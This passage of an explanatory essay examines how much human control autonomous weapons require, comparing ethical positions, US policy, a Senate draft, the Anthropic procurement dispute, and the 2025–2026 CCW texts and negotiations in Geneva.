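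Suppose an officer sends an anti-tank munition over a three-kilometre square of desert for ten minutes. Scouts have found four enemy tanks there and no civilians. This is compatible with the legal and responsibility arguments if tests have shown that the munition works in deserts, and a single warhead can't start a large battle by accident. The officer's reasons for attacking apply to all four crews. Mercy is impossible, though, because the munition can't detect that one crew has hung out a white sheet. Whether the officer has chosen the victims depends on whether sending a munition after four known tanks counts as choosing them or only as describing them.

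The last case is the town of 10,000 people with 100 fighters. Small drones search it for individual fighters, using the classifier that flagged more civilians than fighters. Limiting the search to one street would not solve the problem, because the people on the street change and a fighter there may surrender. A workable veto could help in principle, but a swarm would need many operators. Approval of each strike is the least human involvement that meets every requirement in the table, and it may still not be enough, since the best reviewer in the earlier example approved strikes on 30 civilians.

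The main positions seem to imply these requirements:

| | Ship's gun | Anti-tank munition | Drones in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | A veto, if states agree to the exception | At least approval of each strike, because tanks have crews | A person chooses each target |
| Miller | A veto, if approval would be too slow | A veto, if approval isn't practical | Approval of each strike, if practical |
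| ICRC | Narrow limits, and a veto where feasible | The same | No autonomous attacks on people |
| Wood | Narrow limits | Narrow limits | Limits could give control, but the law might forbid the attack |

### Why people who reject the drones accept the gun

The gun differs from the drones in what it shoots at, how fast it has to act and how predictable the results are. Changing one feature at a time shows how much each matters.

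If the ship's attackers are crewed aircraft rather than missiles, the gun has human victims and every dignity argument applies. Amoroso and Tamburrini would no longer accept supervision alone, because their exception covers only objects. Miller might accept it in a mass attack. Many people would probably side with Miller because the pilots are trying to sink the ship, but that is an argument from self-defence and doesn't show that a person chose the victims.

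Speed matters less than its prominence in the debate suggests. It explains why armies let weapons fire without human approval, but it doesn't make doing so harmless. If a missile took an hour to arrive, the crew could easily approve the shot, and the rule on precautions might require them to check what they were shooting at. But firing automatically still wouldn't wrong the target, because a missile isn't a person. In the town, a drone might react to a gunman faster than any person could but be no better at telling whether he was a gunman.

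The same gun would be less predictable on a ship beneath a busy airline route, and its automatic mode would be alarming there even though its target would still be a missile. Conversely, if the drones in the town never made a mistake and spared every civilian and everyone who surrendered, the legal argument would lose most of its force, but someone who thinks that a person must choose each victim would object as strongly as before.

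The gun is therefore acceptable mainly because its targets have no people in them, which removes the dignity arguments, and its surroundings are predictable, which answers most of the legal and responsibility arguments. In a 2019 statement to the CCW, the ICRC suggested that armies' existing use of autonomous weapons might reflect ethical boundaries of this kind. That may be so, but armies may also have chosen radars and missiles as targets because older sensors could recognise them most easily.

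### Approvals made in seconds

If dignity requires a person to choose the victim, a hurried approval may be no better than a machine's decision. A reviewer who approves a name after 20 seconds because the software proposed it has hardly chosen the victim. She has no reason of her own for killing this man, and she has seen nothing about him that might move her to spare him. She was able to think about his life, but because she didn't, that ability did no more for him than the conscript's did for the sentry.

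Under the dignity arguments, an approval is wrong if the approver contributes nothing to it, however long the review takes. A soldier who turns a corner and finds a man aiming at him may fire within half a second, but he has seen the man, and his reason for firing is what the man is doing. The reviewer has twenty seconds, but both her target and her reason come from the software. A ten-minute review of an incomplete file could have the same fault.

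Wood, who also objects to such deference, considers a difficulty for his own view. A senior officer who sets the parameters of target-recommending software and leaves junior staff to act on its output seems to do much the same as an officer who sets the limits of an autonomous weapon, which raises the question of why only the second officer should count as being in control.

Wood replies that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, knowing that the weapon will soon be out of reach, whereas users of decision-support software see its answer before forming their own, which influences their later thinking. He calls this a difference in kind, but it looks more like a difference in habits, since one officer could set the software's confidence threshold with great care and another could launch a munition with little thought. If careful planning can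 justify an unsupervised strike, it should also justify some quick approvals. Anyone who rejects both must hold that somebody has to consider each victim, which is a much more demanding rule than putting a human in the loop.

### One authorisation for many deaths

A commander who orders the bombing of a barracks may kill 200 soldiers with one decision, and few people think that the law of war requires 200 separate decisions. Similarly, Miller sees no need for a separate judgement about each attacker in a mass attack. This is plausible because the same facts justify shooting at all of them. But in the town, evidence that one man is a fighter is not evidence about his neighbour.

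The ICRC reads the law as allowing an attacker to judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation when several strikes serve one military objective, such as destroying the radars of an air-defence system. But the operation must be a finite event with defined limits, and every strike must still be lawful.

The number of strikes also changes what the commander can expect. Suppose that each strike has a 1% chance of killing the wrong person, and that the errors are independent. For 200 strikes, the chance of at least one wrongful death is

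*1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,*

and the average number is two. A commander who authorises them all at once can't say afterwards that such a death was a freak accident. She might still be justified, as she might be with artillery, but she has to justify the two expected deaths and not just a 1% risk.

If people approved each of the 200 strikes separately with the same error rate, two wrong people would still be killed on average, so splitting up the authorisation doesn't help by itself. It helps if the people approving can catch some errors, or can stop after the first wrongful death and find out what happened. A workable veto over the whole operation gives some of the same protection. Without either safeguard, all 200 strikes may be over before anyone knows that the first was a mistake.

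The barracks is the harder case for the view that a person must choose each victim. The commander doesn't know who is asleep inside, so either the bombing wrongs those soldiers or choosing a group is enough. If choosing a group is enough, the officer who sends a munition after four known tanks can say that she chose them, but an officer who orders drones to kill every fighter in the town can't, because he doesn't know whom the drones will classify as a fighter.

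## What states permit and what they have agreed

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. An officer who wants to send drones to kill every fighter in a town would have to consult humanitarian law, her government's policy and perhaps a non-binding text that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026. Humanitarian law might well forbid the attack because of the civilians in the town. But none of the three expressly requires a person to approve each strike.

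### The American directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which took effect in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, and it has no general requirement for a human in the loop.

The phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Somebody could exercise the judgement just before a strike or two days earlier. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended, or else break off or request further input. This resembles prior authorisation within limits, except that the directive sets no maximum time or area. If a commander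 intends two hundred drones to search a city for three days, they do what she intended as long as they stop on time.

The senior review is more demanding. Three senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the expected surroundings requires a new review. A review could catch a weapon whose recognition software works only on familiar terrain, if the reviewers know to look for that problem.

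Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones are exempt from the review, but only if they attack objects. A ship's Phalanx gun qualifies, while an autonomous sentry gun that shoots at people doesn't. So American policy requires an extra layer of approval for such weapons if they attack people, but doesn't ban them.

The officials review a type of weapon, not each use of it. Once they had approved the major's loitering munition, she could launch it over the farmland with nobody supervising it, provided that the law and her rules of engagement allowed the attack. One of the principles for military AI that the directive adopts might prevent this. It requires the department to be able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, and nobody can recall the major's munition. But the principle covers only AI, and a device that compares radar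 signals with a stored library may not count as AI.

### A supplier's objection

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to make its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. One supplier, Anthropic, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the department took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

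According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Anthropic gave two reasons for its position on weapons: the technology was not yet reliable enough, and humans should make the final decision to use force. Better software could eventually remove the first reason, but not the second.

The dispute was partly about who decides how much human involvement a weapon needs. American policy doesn't prohibit weapons with no human in the loop, so a supplier that allows any lawful use has to accept that its model may be used in one. Neither Liang nor Bloomberg reports that the department has put Anthropic's models in such a weapon, though Bloomberg reports that the military used the company's tools in its operations against Iran.

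### New doctrine and a deadline

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further than the directive in presenting less human involvement as the likely future. It anticipates that people will monitor actions that AI initiates, and adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The manual's prediction doesn't authorise anyone to use such a system. The manual acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines to deal with them, but doesn't provide any. The Pentagon has not released the manual, so the public knows its contents only through Bloomberg's account.

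The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The Phalanx, a Navy defensive gun, can do both, so the statement can be true only if the Phalanx does not count as AI. The statement also describes a practice, which is easier to change than a law.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version, so the 2023 rules may no longer be current.

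### What the Senate would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill five days after the memorandum. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would help investigators who now may find only wreckage.

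The bill would therefore require that weapons allow a human on the loop, which is more than the directive requires. But a weapon that allows supervision may still be used without it. For example, an army could buy drones with an abort command and send them into an area where jamming blocks the command.

The bill would also make the senior review a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could not drop it by rewriting its own directive. It would rely on the department's testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, though Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft categorically keeps AI out of only one decision, whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Otherwise the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. A House committee's version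 is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote in the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons in large numbers. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to start work. Congress must authorise the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

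The mission in the memo is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons on a large scale. An unmanned weapon can still have a remote pilot, so the command's name doesn't prove that its drones will choose their own targets. But a force that buys drones faster than it trains pilots will have a strong reason to let the drones choose.

### The text agreed in Geneva

Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block one. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to work out the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Officially, the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had stopped the clock that evening, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

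The group had repeatedly revised its working draft. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or are for some other reason impossible to use lawfully. It would also prohibit using any autonomous weapon when its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". These prohibitions mostly restate existing law and don't require any particular degree of human involvement.

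The December draft dealt with human involvement separately. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways for states to provide it:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The users limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission without a person, for example by learning during the attack.
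- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it destroys or disables itself.
- The users keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

Because the draft said "and/or", a munition with a self-destruct timer could satisfy it even if nobody could call it back, so the draft did not require a veto. It called for prior authorisation within limits but gave no figures for those limits. It also used the word "should" for this, which is weaker than the language of its prohibitions.

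The word "meaningful" doesn't appear in the December draft. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

What the states adopted in September was weaker than what they had been discussing, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In den Bosch gave his own summary a week later, which appears in a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Taken together, the two accounts suggest these differences:

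| | December 2025 draft | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention | Much the same, but not where people have determined the specific target or group |
| Weapons that can't comply with the law | Prohibits their use | Restricts them |
| Human role | Judgement and control, with a list of measures | Control and human judgement, also with measures |
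| Law that users must comply with | International law, especially humanitarian law | The law of armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | Users should give them due regard | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |

Human Rights Watch and In den Bosch agree that the report makes human control necessary for complying with the law, but differ mainly over how valuable this is. In den Bosch called the result monumental, though he was presenting three years of his own work. Human Rights Watch wanted a stronger text but thought this one good enough to start negotiations on. Austria supported Human Rights Watch's account of the final hours, complaining that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

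Some of the deleted text had been added after December. A July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC had asked states to keep this requirement because it put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The final report left out all four words. The limit to military objects had already been removed by July.

Several deletions bear on arguments in the earlier sections. A text that covers only armed conflict does not protect people whose own police use these weapons against them. Without the reference to ethics, the text gives less support to the view that a machine's choice wrongs even a lawful target. Rules on design matter because an operator can abort an attack only if the weapon was built with an abort command.

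### A formation or a class

Shortly before the report's adoption, In den Bosch addressed how large a group of targets can be before the weapon, and not a person, is choosing, according to another machine-made transcript from the United Nations. A "specific group" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it works out which objects belong, the weapon falls within the definition.

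On this reading, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon because its crew chooses types of radar to target. A salvo fired at one line of tanks would probably not count as one.

It is harder to say whether the definition covers the munition sent after four known tanks in the desert. The officer intends to hit those four, but the munition will attack anything in its square that looks like a tank. In den Bosch also stressed that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and this one can select a target from a class. That suggests the definition covers it, whatever the officer intended. But In den Bosch's explanation is not part of the report, and a state that wanted to exempt the munition could argue that it was sent after four particular tanks.

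### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

The main alternative to the September text is a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the use of others. The ICRC (2026) proposes banning those whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people directly. States could keep the rest, subject to the limits described earlier.

The proposal would require different amounts of human involvement for different targets. A person would have to choose the targets of a weapon aimed at people. A weapon aimed at tanks could select its own targets within narrow limits, subject to a human veto where feasible. This suits someone who worries mainly about mistakes. But tanks have crews, so it is a compromise for someone who thinks a person must choose each victim.

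Applied to three cases from the previous section, the various rules seem to have these results:

| | Supervised ship's gun | Anti-tank munition, ten minutes over a desert | Drones hunting fighters in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after senior review | Allowed after senior review, if the attack is lawful |
| Senate draft | Allowed | Allowed if operators can supervise it and intervene | The same, if the attack is lawful |
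| December 2025 draft | Allowed | Allowed within limits, if it can be switched off or destroys itself | Outside the recommended limit to military objects |
| September 2026 report | Allowed | Allowed if the attack is lawful | Apparently allowed if the attack is lawful |
| ICRC proposal | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Banned |

The rules differ most clearly over the drones in the town. If their software improved enough to make the attack lawful, every rule in the table that depends on lawfulness would permit the drones, and only the ICRC's ban would certainly prohibit them.

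The ICRC has reasons to want a ban regardless of the technology. Someone may buy or modify a weapon that an army designed for careful use, then use it carelessly or criminally. Police use is another concern, because human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A drone's ability to tell fighters from civilians wouldn't help police judge whether they could calm someone down instead of using force.

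Sceptics can object that a ban on targeting people would also cover a future weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. The ICRC replies, in part, that promoters of new weapons often promise precision, but today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation. This is a fair warning about such promises, but it doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, because most of the weapons in those conflicts had human operators.

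### Why governments disagree

Russia told the other parties in September that existing humanitarian law fully covers these weapons, and that it saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions. Like Arkin, it also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm attacks do. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

The United States likewise prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the US sought flexibility even in the non-binding text, including on human judgement. That would fit its directive, which leaves the Pentagon to work out what level of judgement is appropriate.

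Both positions let each state interpret the requirement for itself, so it may not constrain anyone. Russia could say that the V2U is under human control because an officer launched it, and no other state could point to a rule that the officer had broken. Austria similarly argues that a multitude of national interpretations would undermine the law. It therefore wants legal clarity, and it thinks that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate won't settle anything.

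Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, joined the September consensus but recorded many reservations. In its view, the report creates no new obligations. It also thinks the references to human control set no standard beyond existing law and don't require constant, direct control of a weapon. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it doesn't want the report to bind it indirectly to that treaty's rules. It also wants to protect its research and industry, and said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

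China and the United Kingdom committed to less. China supports developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, as long as every party can accept the mandate. Britain values the CCW because it combines legal, military and technical expertise and bases the discussion on humanitarian law. In September it wanted a new mandate with broad support but didn't say whether the result should be binding. A treaty requiring human control would demand nothing of Britain beyond what its minister promised in 2013.

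Supporters of new rules also argue that the law leaves a gap in accountability. In den Bosch explained in March, according to ThePrint, that humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. To address this, the December draft stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and it would have required states to keep a responsible chain of command and investigate incidents. In the case of the nine soldiers who had surrendered, such rules would not make anyone guilty, but they would require the army to find out what had happened.

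Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, thinks the delay is dangerous because armies are already using the weapons. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the September text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported starting negotiations on a binding treaty. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, making up about 55% of its members. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly decides by majority, so five opponents couldn't stop the resolution, but it doesn't bind them because the Assembly can't impose a treaty on any state.

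The CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had the power to start negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal talks on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

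After hours of argument over the mandate's wording, states agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They chose "develop" because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". States left open whether the instrument will be binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The ICRC and the seven states want this structure. But he described the prohibitions as applying under humanitarian law, and a ban on weapons that humanitarian law already forbids would be much narrower than the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people.

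A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch complained that it did not establish the steps needed to adopt new rules.

Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare for a process outside the CCW, where no single country could block the result. States made the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way, and the ICRC cites both as successful bans. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. If Israel stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not have to change how it uses the Harpy. The treaty might still discourage sales and make the weapons harder to defend in public.
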